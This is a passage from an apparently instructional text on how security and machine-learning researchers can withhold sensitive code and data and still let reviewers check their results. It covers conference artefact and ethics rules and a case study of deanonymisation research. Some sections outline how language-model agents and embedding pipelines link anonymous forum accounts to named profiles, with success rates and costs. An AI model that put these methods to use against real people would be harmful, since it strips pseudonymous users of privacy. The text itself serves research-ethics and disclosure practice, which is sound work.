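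The stronger evidence comes from repeating the original experiments. Across 18 language models, accuracy was about 10% lower than on the real data, but the models ranked in the same order. GPT-4 came first with 76%. Having written the comments may have helped it, but it had also come first on the real data. Real people sometimes state outright where they live and what they earn, and Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to their instructions, which led the agents to avoid doing so.

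The synthetic dataset SynthPAI lets outsiders compare models and test defences without exposing anyone. For example, GPT-4 still inferred location about half the time after a commercial tool had removed the explicit clues. The dataset cannot show how often an attack succeeds against real people, because the success rate there depends on how many clues the generator leaves. Yukhymenko and colleagues accept that someone could use it to train an attack.

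The forum team would face a harder version of this problem. It would need pairs of synthetic forum accounts and professional profiles, and it could make the matching as easy or difficult as it liked by adding or removing shared details. The team should set the rules for generating the pairs before it runs the attack, publish those rules, and report the real and synthetic success rates together. Before release, it should also compare each synthetic record with the most similar real ones to check for copied facts.

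### Grant access on request

When files are released on request, the paper gives a contact address and the researchers decide who receives them. In principle, an approved colleague can check everything. This form is easy to set up, which is probably why it is so common, but it keeps out some legitimate researchers and lets in some people who should not have the files.

The evidence on the first failure is strong, though it comes from medicine. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, requested the data behind 1,792 papers in BioMed Central journals, all of which included a statement that the data would be shared. They received it for only 122 papers, or 6.8%. Researchers change jobs, lose files or have no time to prepare them, and nobody makes them reply. A team with sensitive data has more reasons to hesitate.

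There is less evidence on how well researchers screen the requests they do answer. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe the usual method as "error-prone ad-hoc Googling". A researcher can look up a name and a university page, but can't easily tell whether the person writing is the person on the page. Screening by identity also doesn't work for anonymous peer reviewers, who can't ask the authors for access without revealing who they are.

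Two studies of suicide risk made different choices about what to release. Roy and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation*, trained a model to predict from people's tweets whether they will express suicidal thoughts, with an AUC of 0.88. They withheld the code because of the tool's "sensitive and potentially stigmatizing nature". *Integrating speech biomarkers and large language models for adolescent suicide risk detection* (2026) made its code public and offered the data "upon reasonable request" to one named contact. The difference makes some sense, because anyone can collect a stranger's tweets, while few people have suitable recordings of a teenager's voice.

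The restriction on the Twitter tool limited who could test it. A member of the original team led *Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* (2024), which checked the tool against survey answers from two new groups. The results were broadly favourable, but few participants reported severe suicidal thoughts, and the researchers did not correct for the number of statistical tests they ran. An independent group could not have run this check without the code, though it might have reached the same conclusion.

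### Let a third party manage access

Under managed access, an organisation decides who gets the material by vetting applicants, and holds them to conditions. The most developed precedent comes from biology. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers used AI protein-design tools to rewrite dangerous proteins such as ricin. The rewritten versions evaded the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders for such proteins. When the researchers published in *Science* in October 2025, they placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation.

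Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts judges the request. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most critical software. Approved users sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS closes. An endowment pays for the work over the long term.

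An approved researcher can replicate and extend the study, which neither synthetic data nor abstracted results fully allow. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used the scheme again for the supplementary data of a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Microsoft's account gives no figures for how many people applied, how many IBBIS accepted or how long applicants waited, so it is hard to say how well the scheme works for outsiders.

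Approved users who receive a copy can still leak it. Some archives prevent bulk copying by keeping the data inside a controlled computing environment, where researchers work remotely. SOMAR's *Data Access Application Guide* describes this arrangement for social-media data. The archive checks the research team and allows access to the datasets it hosts itself only inside its environment. This would suit the forum team's profiles. A reviewer could rerun the matching there, but only with a language model that runs inside the environment, because querying a commercial service would send the profiles outside it.

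Vetting every user for every item released would waste effort. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* describes seven levels of access with increasing requirements, and argues that dividing data into only public and restricted is no longer adequate. NTI, a non-profit security organisation, interviewed more than 20 experts for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which also recommends tiers based on risk and adds that security must be balanced against equitable access. For instance, a rule that applicants need a university address is easy to apply but excludes independent researchers and many small defenders.

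### Who should judge requests

The researchers should not judge requests alone. In *The Ethics of Dangerous Code*, a commentary on the Twitter study, Neuroskeptic argues that an independent committee should decide whether to publish sensitive code. Besides the pretext problem Crootof described, authors may be too focused on the code's benefits to notice its dangers.

The same reasons apply to requests for access, with the added problem that a request may come from a competitor or someone who suspects the result is wrong. A small panel would be enough for most projects. It should include someone from outside the team, someone who understands how attackers could use the material, and someone who can speak for the people in the data. The researchers can answer the panel's technical questions without voting.

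The panel should publish its criteria, set a deadline for answering requests, give reasons for refusals and allow appeals. It should also publish how many requests it has received and approved, so that outsiders can tell whether it grants access in practice.

### Delay the release or stage it

Delaying release gives defenders time to respond, and reviewers can still check everything afterwards. The protein team worked confidentially with suppliers and biosecurity organisations for ten months, and published only after the suppliers had widely adopted improved software. When a fix is likely but its timing is uncertain, tying release to an event like this is safer than choosing a date. But if the fix never comes, the team may withhold the material indefinitely, so it should also set a date for reviewing the decision.

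In a staged release, the team starts with a weaker version or a smaller group of users and watches what happens, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Anthropic began with a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restricted first stage made outside checks difficult. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, had to rely on public evidence to examine Anthropic's claims. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

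Releasing in stages helps only if the team can observe misuse between stages and is prepared to stop. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, but a university team that posts code usually learns only how many people downloaded it. Such a team should write down in advance what would make it cancel the next stage.

Neither form is suitable when time does not reduce the danger. Waiting six months to release the forum profiles would protect nobody, because the users would be just as identifiable afterwards.

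### Attach a licence with restrictions

A licence can allow everyone to download an artefact but forbid certain uses. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. The licence forbids, among other things, using the model to generate or spread personal information that could harm someone, and it requires anyone who shares the model to pass on the restrictions.

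The main attraction of a licence that forbids particular uses is that reviewers lose nothing. It makes the work harder for others to reuse, because such a licence does not meet the usual definition of open source and some companies and projects will avoid it. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing a licence according to the data, the foreseeable uses and the law. It also recommends considering restricted access, though it says this is not always beneficial.

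A stalker will ignore the licence, and the team will rarely find out. Even well-meaning users often overlook warnings about what they download. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public database had flagged as unsafe. Open-source projects still referred to 3,757 of them, in more than 21,000 places in their code. Those developers were risking their own systems, so there is little reason to expect people whose misuse would harm only others to be more careful.

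A licence is still useful with organisations that have lawyers and care about their reputations, and it gives a hosting site grounds to remove a tool built for a purpose the licence forbids. A team can reasonably add one to a low-risk release, but having a licence is a poor reason to publish something the team would otherwise withhold.

### Commit to the files that stay private

Several of these forms leave reviewers unsure whether the team will later alter the withheld files, for example after someone questions the results. A cryptographic commitment would expose any change without revealing the files. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The standard function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit string, and changing one letter of the file changes the string completely.

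1. The team puts the withheld files into one archive, A, and keeps that exact archive. Packing the same files again may change a hidden timestamp and therefore the hash.
2. It generates a random string, r, of 256 bits and keeps it secret.
3. It joins r and A and computes the hash, h = SHA-256(r ‖ A), where ‖ means "followed by".
4. It prints h in the paper, or in another public place with a reliable date.
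5. If a dispute arises, the team gives A and r to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the result equals h, the archive is the one the team had when it published.

To cheat, the team would need two different archives with the same hash. The best known general method takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts to find such a pair, far more than any computer could make. The random string r prevents an attacker from guessing the contents and checking each guess against the hash. If the archive held only a ten-digit phone number and the team hashed it without r, an attacker could try all ten billion numbers on a graphics card within seconds.

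A team that may want to show an auditor only some of the files can hash each file separately, with its own random string, and publish the hashes. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) keeps a public and a restricted set of artefacts and offers reviewers and affected providers a commitment to the restricted set.

A commitment proves only that the files have not changed. A team could just as easily commit to invented data, so an auditor still has to examine the contents. The hash also helps only if someone checks it. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the code they analysed that developers checked hashes before loading models, and a hash in a paper is equally useless if nobody asks for the archive. The archive must also be kept for auditors, which conflicts with destroying personal data promptly. The forum team could resolve this by setting a period for audits and destroying the profiles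 when it ends.

### Compare the forms and combine them

| Form | What reviewers can still check | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test without the attack | The scoring, and other systems on the same test | Nobody outside can confirm that the attack works as described | Others use the test to improve an attack |
| Finding without details | Whether the claim is plausible | Little independent checking | The idea is enough for a skilled attacker, or a reworded example identifies someone |
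| Synthetic data | The procedure and the ranking of methods | Work to build and validate the data | The success rate does not carry over to real people, or real facts leak in |
| Access on request | Everything, if the team agrees | Time spent on each request | No reply, biased refusals or poor vetting |
| Managed access | Everything in the tier granted | Staff, funding and waiting time | An approved user leaks a copy, or vetting excludes legitimate users |
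| Delay or stages | Little at first, more later | Slower science | The fix never comes, or nobody notices misuse between stages |
| Licence with restrictions | Everything | Some people cannot reuse the work | Attackers ignore it |

Most projects need a combination of release forms, because no single form suits both the people in the data and the reviewers. For each withheld file, a team can identify which of the paper's claims depends on it, then find the least revealing way to check that claim. The forum team might publish its scoring script and synthetic pairs, place the real profiles in a controlled environment for a fixed period, and print a commitment to them in the paper. Outsiders could then run the script on the synthetic pairs, and an approved auditor could confirm the success rate on the real profiles.

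The team should decide on the matching code separately, because it endangers people outside the dataset. If the team restricts the code, it should review the restriction regularly, perhaps every six months, and repeat the rebuild test each time.

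## Justify the decision to reviewers

A team has to justify what it withholds to peer reviewers, who may reject the paper if they find the reasons weak. Each conference or journal sets its own rules for this justification. The four leading conferences in computer security are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. USENIX Security's requirements changed every year between 2025 and 2027, so a paper prepared from an old call for papers can be rejected for missing a formal requirement.

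### What USENIX Security has asked for since 2025

The USENIX association told authors submitting to its 2025 conference to share their artefacts by default. Authors who could not share something had to justify this in detail, and the call for papers gave only one example of a valid reason, a licensing restriction. The deadline for making artefacts available fell after acceptance, so reviewers might never see them. Every paper also had to discuss ethics, even if its authors thought the subject did not apply. USENIX warned that it could reject papers that broke the sharing policy, and could bar authors from future rounds if they promised artefacts and did not deliver them.

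In 2026 USENIX moved the artefact deadline up to the day of submission so that reviewers could use the artefacts. It also required an ethics appendix and an open science appendix, each up to a page long. The open science appendix lists the artefacts and explains why any are missing. Licensing was still a valid reason for withholding an artefact, and USENIX now also mentioned harm connected with study subjects and the risk that an attack method could be misused before defences are in place.

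Under USENIX's 2026 call for artefacts, authors who fail to convince reviewers that they have good reason to withhold artefacts must submit them or lose the paper's acceptance. Authors may withhold only the files their reason covers, so a team with proprietary data still has to publish its code. For sensitive files, USENIX recommends the restricted-access feature of repositories such as Zenodo, which store a file permanently but let its authors decide who can download it. Authors who restrict harmless files in this way also lose their acceptance. A team should therefore decide before submitting what it will do if reviewers reject its justification. The forum team should withdraw its paper rather than publish the profiles.

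The USENIX ethics appendix for 2026 followed the stakeholder analysis described earlier. Authors had to list the people affected, the possible harms, and what they had done to reduce them. They also had to justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it. USENIX did not accept approval from a university ethics board as a substitute, because such boards are not expected to know security research well. It also did not accept precedent as a justification, since a decision that was right a few years ago may be wrong after the technology has changed. This matters for anyone who plans to release an attack tool because an earlier paper released a similar one. Authors who had found a vulnerability also had to state whom they had told and what happened as a result.

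USENIX made the ethics appendix optional for 2027 but strongly encourages one. Reviewers still evaluate the ethics of every paper, and they can ask for more information or recommend rejection on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established methods to need little analysis and wants authors to focus on new or substantial risks. A study that attacks real people's privacy carries such a risk, so it should include the appendix anyway.

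USENIX still requires the open science appendix, but it now lists "adversarial risk" as a reason for not publishing an artefact, without the earlier condition that defences are still to come. The change matters for attacks that nobody can fix. In 2027 the forum team can simply argue that the risk is serious, whereas in 2026 it would have had to argue that a clause about waiting for defences covered a method against which no complete defence is likely.

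### The 2027 procedure for files that stay private

The second submission round for 2027 closes on 26 January. A team with sensitive files would go through these steps, which follow the call for papers from USENIX:

1. List in the open science appendix every artefact that reviewers need to evaluate the paper's main contributions, and how they can get it.
2. Upload the artefacts by 29 January, three days after the paper. The team has to remove names, institutions and old version histories, because reviewers must not learn who wrote the paper. The links cannot change after the paper deadline, and the files cannot change after the three days.
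3. Include the private files in this upload if at all possible, and mark them in the appendix as files that will not become public.
4. Explain in the appendix why any remaining file cannot go even to the reviewers.
5. After acceptance, publish everything else at a stable address. Acceptance depends on this, and a separate committee checks the link.

Artefact evaluation, in which that committee also tests whether the artefacts work and reproduce the paper's results, remains optional.

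The third and fourth steps set different standards. Adversarial risk is an accepted reason for keeping a file from the public, but the examples USENIX gives for keeping one from reviewers are non-disclosure agreements and legal constraints. Although these are only examples, a team that withholds its attack code from reviewers merely because the code is dangerous will probably struggle to justify that. The forum profiles fit the fourth step better, since data protection law or the terms of the team's ethics approval may forbid sharing them with strangers in other countries. The team could then submit the code and synthetic pairs, and explain why the profiles are missing.

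Authors can also delay the paper itself. USENIX publishes papers from the first round soon after the final versions arrive on 14 January 2027, but on request it will hold one back until the conference opens on 11 August. That gives a vendor almost seven more months to finish a fix.

### How safe confidential review is

Confidential review lets somebody outside the team check a result without making the files public. For 2027, USENIX limits access to the committee members assigned to the paper and treats artefacts as confidentially as manuscripts. Artefact evaluators worked under similar terms in 2026, when USENIX assigned at least two to each submission and told them to keep no part of it afterwards. Artefacts that would never be public could still earn badges for working and for reproducing the paper's results. A reproduction badge is valuable evidence for a withheld attack tool because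 it shows that people with no stake in the paper ran the tool and got the same result.

These measures depend on reviewers keeping their word, and they do not protect a file from theft. In January 2026, ACM CCS announced that a breach of HotCRP, its submission system, had let outsiders download about 500 PDF files and attachments submitted to that year's conference. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P also use HotCRP.

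Giving reviewers a link to a dangerous file avoids the risk of putting it in the submission system, but the team would not find out if a stranger used the link, because USENIX forbids tracking on such links to protect reviewers' anonymity. The team could encrypt the file and ask the programme chairs, who run the review, to send the password to the assigned reviewers separately. For material whose leak could not be undone, such as the forum profiles, it could ask the chairs whether reviewers may run the scoring script in a controlled environment instead of receiving a copy. It should ask well before the deadline, because the chairs may need to consult the archive and the three days for uploads are too short for that.

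### The other security conferences

| Conference | Sharing artefacts | Files that stay private | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Compulsory unless justified | Reviewers can see them in confidence | Appendix strongly encouraged |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Compulsory unless justified | Authors justify each one | Section compulsory if the paper raises concerns |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Strongly encouraged | No artefact evaluation if they will never be public | Statement compulsory for every paper |
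| NDSS 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Sharing is voluntary | Ethics committee examines flagged papers |

ACM CCS has the policy closest to that of USENIX Security. Its *Call for Papers* for 2026 made an open science appendix compulsory and allowed up to three extra days for the artefacts. In its template, CCS asked authors to justify each missing artefact explicitly and encouraged them to offer a partial, synthetic or redacted version that would still let reviewers assess the method. This is more helpful than only asking for reasons, because it directs authors towards something reviewers can use. The accepted reasons included the risk of releasing an attack "prematurely", so a team that wanted to withhold one permanently would have had to argue its case, as at USENIX in 2026. The *Call for Papers* for AsiaCCS 2027, a related conference, also requires an open science appendix, but a link to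 the artefacts or a valid reason for their absence is enough.

IEEE S&P 2027 encourages authors to supply artefacts but requires them to complete an ethics field when they register a paper. They may enter "None", though the organisers would like them to explain how they reached that conclusion. Authors who present a new attack tool should discuss in detail whether and how people could use it for harm, and those who handle personal information must describe how they protected the people it identifies. Anyone who has found a vulnerability must disclose it by the deadline for replying to reviewers, except in unusual circumstances. The conference does not accept papers conditionally, so authors who leave their reasoning out of the submission may not get a chance to add it.

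Artefact evaluation at IEEE S&P is less suitable for withheld material because the committee expects every artefact it evaluates to become public eventually. It can wait for an embargo on an exploit to end, but it will not evaluate proprietary artefacts that will never be released. A permanently private set of embeddings could therefore have earned a badge at USENIX Security in 2026, but probably could not earn one at S&P in 2027.

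NDSS strongly encourages authors to publish the artefacts of accepted papers and submit them for evaluation. A team has more freedom to withhold its data there, but it should still explain the decision. Reviewers who cannot see the data will wonder why, and the team may submit the same paper to USENIX Security next if NDSS rejects it.

### Machine-learning venues ask for safeguards

Security conferences increasingly assume that authors will release everything and ask for a reason when they don't. Machine-learning venues mostly ask instead what could go wrong if authors release a risky model or dataset, and what they have done about it.

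Under the code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before they get the model. A code of conduct is a weak safeguard against a stalker, who will accept any terms, but it would at least let the team refuse people who do not give a name. NeurIPS also asks authors to expose as little identifying information as possible in datasets, unless the people concerned have consented, and to state the intended use of what they release in a licence.

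NeurIPS asks for enough information to reproduce the results, but this "can include" code, data, weights or a description of the computing resources, so authors have some choice about how to provide it. A team that describes its method fully but withholds its embeddings could plausibly meet that standard without the formal justification that USENIX Security would require for the same paper.

NeurIPS puts its more concrete requirements in a checklist that authors complete when they submit. One question concerns safeguards for releasing data or models that people could easily misuse. Authors can mark such a question as not applicable, as the geolocation paper *GeoLocSFT* did, but that answer depends on their own view of the risk. A reviewer who disagrees has to notice the answer and object.

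The journal TMLR expects authors to discuss possible harms and ways to reduce them. If a new attack might give malicious people an unfair advantage, authors should also present defences or other mitigations, which TMLR describes as standard in computer security. That is reasonable for an attack on a classifier, but a team that has shown how to link forum accounts to names may have no defence beyond advice to users. TMLR also suggests replacing a harmful application with a harmless one where the choice is incidental, such as classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. The forum team can't do this because its study is about identifying people. In such cases, TMLR asks authors to examine critically whether the scientific merits outweigh the harm.

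Some of TMLR's questions about data apply almost exactly to the forum study. For data from a public forum, TMLR asks whether the users consented and, if not, why not. It also asks how people can have their records removed where the law gives them that right. Removal is a practical reason not to release the data publicly, since a team can delete a record from its own server but not from copies other people have downloaded.

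ICML, another large machine-learning conference, allows an impact statement outside the page limit in its 2026 call for papers. Its reviewer instructions forbid distributing submitted code or using it for anything except the review, so a team can show its code to reviewers in confidence there too.

The two fields differ only in emphasis. IEEE S&P asks about harm, and NeurIPS asks for openness. But the emphasis affects who has to speak up. A team that withholds its data from USENIX Security without saying so has broken a rule, while the greater danger at a machine-learning venue is that a team releases a harmful dataset and nobody asks about it. A team that may submit to both kinds of venue should write one statement that covers what it withholds and why, and what it releases and how it has limited the risk.

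### Inconsistent rules and statements written to satisfy them

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), studied how the four leading security conferences handle ethics. They analysed 99 calls for papers published between 1998 and 2025, along with review forms and messages from the chairs, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. USENIX Security was the first of the four to mention research ethics in a call for papers, in 2013, followed by NDSS in 2015 and the other two in 2017.

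The interviewees' main complaints were about consistency and education. Half said the guidelines changed every year, even at the same conference. One had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Only seven of the 20 reported any training in ethics. Several interviewees wanted concrete examples, and several suggested a template or checklist. Hantke and colleagues recommend shared rules and teaching material, overseen by a body that serves all the conferences, and have started a public wiki as a first step.

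Compulsory ethics sections divided the interviewees. More than half said that writing one helped them think about their research, and some argued that the most troubling papers come from people who don't realise ethics applies to them. But one former chair said of the new requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Another senior researcher feared that strict enforcement would produce minimal effort, much as complicated password rules led people to reuse passwords. There were already signs of this, as two junior researchers said they copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. The study interviewed 20 volunteers, who were probably more interested in ethics than most researchers, so it cannot show how common this is.

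Hantke and colleagues also report that the new requirement led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first round of USENIX Security 2025, primarily because ethics sections were missing. This figure almost certainly refers to papers rejected on formal grounds, since leading security conferences reject most of their submissions. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, cites the chairs' figures, which show that they rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking submission policies, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second. If 245 papers were more than 20% of the first round, the second round had over 1,160 submissions, and the rate of such rejections was at most about 9%. Authors apparently learned to include the section, but the figures do not show whether they also thought harder about ethics.

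Hantke and colleagues still favour a compulsory ethics section for every paper, with clearly defined exceptions. They suggest that authors could check whether they qualify for an exception by using the four main questions in the 2026 USENIX guidelines, which cover stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed. USENIX moved away from a compulsory section for 2027. The study describes USENIX Security as the only one of the four conferences with a compulsory section, but this seems out of date. *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, the conference's call for papers, required an ethics section in every paper, even if it contained only the word "None".

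An open science appendix can become as formulaic as an ethics section. Authors can easily copy a stock sentence about sensitive data, and a busy reviewer may accept it. Compulsory appendices show when authors have withheld something, but reviewers still have to judge the reasons.

### A strong justification and a weak one

Suppose the forum team wants to withhold the embeddings of its professional profiles. Here is a weak justification:

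> We cannot release our embeddings because of ethical concerns and because the data is sensitive. They are available from us on reasonable request.

A stronger version might read as follows. All the numbers are invented.

> We withhold one file, the embeddings of 40,000 professional profiles, although the matching results in section 5 depend on it. The profiles belong to real people who did not agree to take part. To test what the file reveals, we took 1,000 of these profiles from the open web, embedded them again and searched the file for each one. The correct vector came first 970 times, so anyone with the same public embedding model could find out who is in our dataset. We then added noise until the correct vector came first only 50 times, but this reduced our matching accuracy from 61% to 12%, so readers could not use the protected file to check our result. Reviewers can run our scoring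 script on the original file in a university archive, using accounts that the chairs distribute. We publish the script, a cryptographic commitment to the withheld file, and 5,000 synthetic pairs with their embeddings, on which accuracy is 66%. The archive will let approved auditors run the script for two years and will then delete the file.

A reviewer can argue with the second statement. They might object that the noise was badly chosen, that a smaller sample of vectors would be safe to release, or that two years is too short. The team can answer each objection or look for an answer. The weak statement leaves a reviewer nothing to examine, because it would fit any paper with any data. It is also slightly contradictory, since it calls the embeddings too sensitive to release and then offers them to anyone whose request seems reasonable, without saying who decides or on what grounds.

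The stronger statement also links the file to a particular result, so reviewers know what they would have to take on trust if they couldn't see the file. It then gives reviewers a way to check that result, and everyone else a less complete way to check it. The noise test matters because reviewers will ask why the team didn't release a protected version. If the matching had still worked on the noisy vectors, the team would have had a reason to consider releasing them, after testing them against attackers who know about the noise.

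A justification can be short. In their own open science appendix, Hantke and colleagues take one sentence to explain that they withhold their interview transcripts because readers might identify the speakers, and they point to a fuller explanation elsewhere in the paper. Very few people have chaired these conferences, so even a job title could identify someone. For the same reason, they left the interviewees' numbers off the quotations and slightly changed some of the wording. They publish the interview guide, the scheme they used to classify the answers, the survey results and the analysis scripts. Readers can see how the researchers worked and why the transcripts are missing, though they can't check the interpretation of any particular interview.

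The forum team should justify its decision separately for each kind of file. Protecting the privacy of the people in the dataset is a good reason to withhold their embeddings, but not the matching code, which contains nobody's data. To withhold the code as well, the team would have to show that releasing it would help attackers more than defenders. It could report the result of its rebuild test. If a colleague rebuilt the code from the paper in an afternoon, reviewers would have good reason to ask what withholding it achieves.

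## A worked case: withholding code and data in deanonymisation research

The forum study is invented, but a real team faced almost the same decision. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to link accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to named LinkedIn profiles. In February 2026 they published the results and an outline of the method, but withheld the code and data.

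The second version of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* gives success rates for three matching tests. The abstract listed at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives no figures and leaves out one of the tests, in which the team split Reddit histories by date.

### How the team tested the attack without unmasking forum users

Usually only the owner of an anonymous account can confirm who wrote the posts, so researchers who unmask strangers can't easily tell whether they are right. Lermen and colleagues instead tested their attack on Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then checked whether the attack could match the profiles again. In other tests, they split a Reddit user's history in two and treated the parts as separate accounts. They did not attack any truly pseudonymous accounts on either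 site, and ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study.

One attack used an agent, a language model that can search the web by itself. Given a summary of each user's posts, the agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each profile cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

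The team also built a pipeline that takes a LinkedIn profile and looks for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. An embedding search produces a shortlist, then language models choose a candidate and rate their confidence. The pipeline answers only when that confidence exceeds a set threshold. Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers recall, the share of findable people whom the attack correctly finds. The team tested the pipeline on 987 people, all of whom had an account among the 89,000.

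| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method based on fixed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The last figure depends on very few mistakes. 45.1% of 987 people is 445 correct answers, so 99% precision allows only four or five wrong ones, and nine would have lowered it to 98%. In a separate test of how the attack scales, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% recall for the same number of candidates at the same precision. Two runs could plausibly differ this much when the threshold depends on so few errors, but an outsider can't check that explanation without the team's files.

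Success on Reddit varied with how much people had written about themselves. The full attack matched 38.4% of users at 99% precision when the team split their histories by date, leaving a gap of a year. It matched 2.8% when it could use only film reviews from different Reddit communities.

### What the figures mean for 10,000 people

Suppose an attacker looks for the accounts of 10,000 people, all of whom have one in the pool. At 45.1% recall the attacker finds 4,510 of them. If those are 99% of the answers, the number of wrong answers is

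$$4{,}510 \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 46.$$

In each of the 46 wrong matches, the attacker links a stranger's posts to a named person, and the attacker does not know which matches are wrong. The attacker gets no match for the remaining 5,444 people. At the lower recall of 33.0%, the attacker would correctly identify 3,300 people and misidentify about 33.

In practice, many of the people an attacker looks for have no account to find, and every answer about them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of people who have an account in the pool, and r the recall. Let w be the share of those people for whom the attack picks the wrong account, and f the share of people without an account for whom it picks one anyway. Then

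$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi (r + w) + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In the example, w is 46 in 10,000, or 0.46%. The team studied unmatched people only in its Reddit tests, so the table uses two hypothetical values of f for a search covering 10,000 people.

| People with an account to find | Correct answers | Wrong answers (precision) if f is 0.46% | Wrong answers (precision) if f is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
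| 10,000 | 4,510 | 46 (99%) | 46 (99%) |
| 1,000 | 451 | 46 (91%) | 185 (71%) |
| 100 | 45 | 46 (50%) | 198 (19%) |

An attacker can make wrong answers rare again by requiring more confidence, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that on Reddit this still leaves at least 9% recall at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 has a match. That estimate is fragile because the test included about 5,000 unmatched accounts, and the formula gives 90% precision only if the attack made no wrong guesses about them. A single wrong guess would have reduced precision to about 4%.

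Recall would probably also be lower for people who are trying to stay anonymous. Someone who links to a LinkedIn profile has little reason to hide an employer or a city, and Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their recall. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to other people better than recall does. Recall also fell as the pool of candidates grew, from 68.3% among 1,000 to 55.2% among 89,000 at 90% precision.

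### What the team withheld and why

| Material | Decision |
|---|---|
| Outline of the method, models used, rules for removing identifiers | Published |
| Success rates with margins of error | Published |
| Prompts for processing Reddit comments | Published in an appendix |
| The web agent, its exact prompts and its tool configurations | Withheld |
| Code for the matching pipeline | Withheld |
| Processed datasets | Withheld |

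Lermen and colleagues argue that defences typically do not exist once the data are available, so there is no fix to wait for. They add that the datasets consist of real people's profiles, which should not become research artefacts merely because they are public today. They also say that releasing the code would "needlessly make it trivial" to try the attack on people who really are anonymous.

The case for withholding the data is strong. A Hacker News user can delete the link to their LinkedIn profile, but a published dataset would preserve it. The processed Reddit data are also more revealing than the comments themselves, because the pipeline reduces hundreds of comments to a short list of the traits that best distinguish their author. The team's ethics and open science statements do not discuss the embeddings separately. Publishing them would risk embedding inversion, and would also give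 an attacker a ready-made index of 89,000 forum users to search for a match to any LinkedIn profile.

The argument for withholding the code is hard to reconcile with the argument for publishing the paper. Lermen and colleagues justify publication by saying that any moderately sophisticated actor can already do what they did. If so, withholding the code does not stop such actors. The two arguments are compatible only if the restriction is aimed at less capable people, a group Shevlane and Dafoe also single out in their framework. The published prompts make the boundary less clear because they help the same people, although they are of little use for searching the open web.

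The team's handling of notification is harder to defend. Their ethics statement says that platforms and model providers need to know about the risk, but doesn't mention warning them before publication. The paper recommends that platforms limit bulk access to user data and detect automated collection, and even a few weeks' notice would have given them time to start.

### The Netflix Prize attack

Lermen and colleagues cite earlier researchers who also withheld attack code, including Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov. In 2008, Narayanan and Shmatikov linked anonymous film ratings, which Netflix had published for a competition, to public profiles on the film site IMDb. They compared ratings and dates, and gave more weight to obscure films because a shared obscure film is better evidence that two accounts belong to one person. Lermen and colleagues rebuilt the method for films and weighted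 each film by 1/log(1 + c), where c is its number of ratings, so a film with ten ratings counts nearly five times as much as one with 100,000.

This precedent gives only modest support for withholding code. Other researchers could adapt the method from its description, as Lermen and colleagues did. The main obstacle for attackers was that the method needed structured data such as star ratings, and the adapted version identified almost nobody on Hacker News. Language models remove much of that obstacle because they can extract comparable facts from ordinary prose.

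Agents also do better on the original problem. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the Netflix data in the setting with the least information about each person. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. The paper links to public code under the name of its benchmark, InferLink, so not all researchers studying this threat follow the custom of withholding.

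### Li's attack and Anthropic's published interviews

The closer precedent involved people whose names were not public. On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and used a language model with web search to look for the publications. She found the publications for six of the interviews. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

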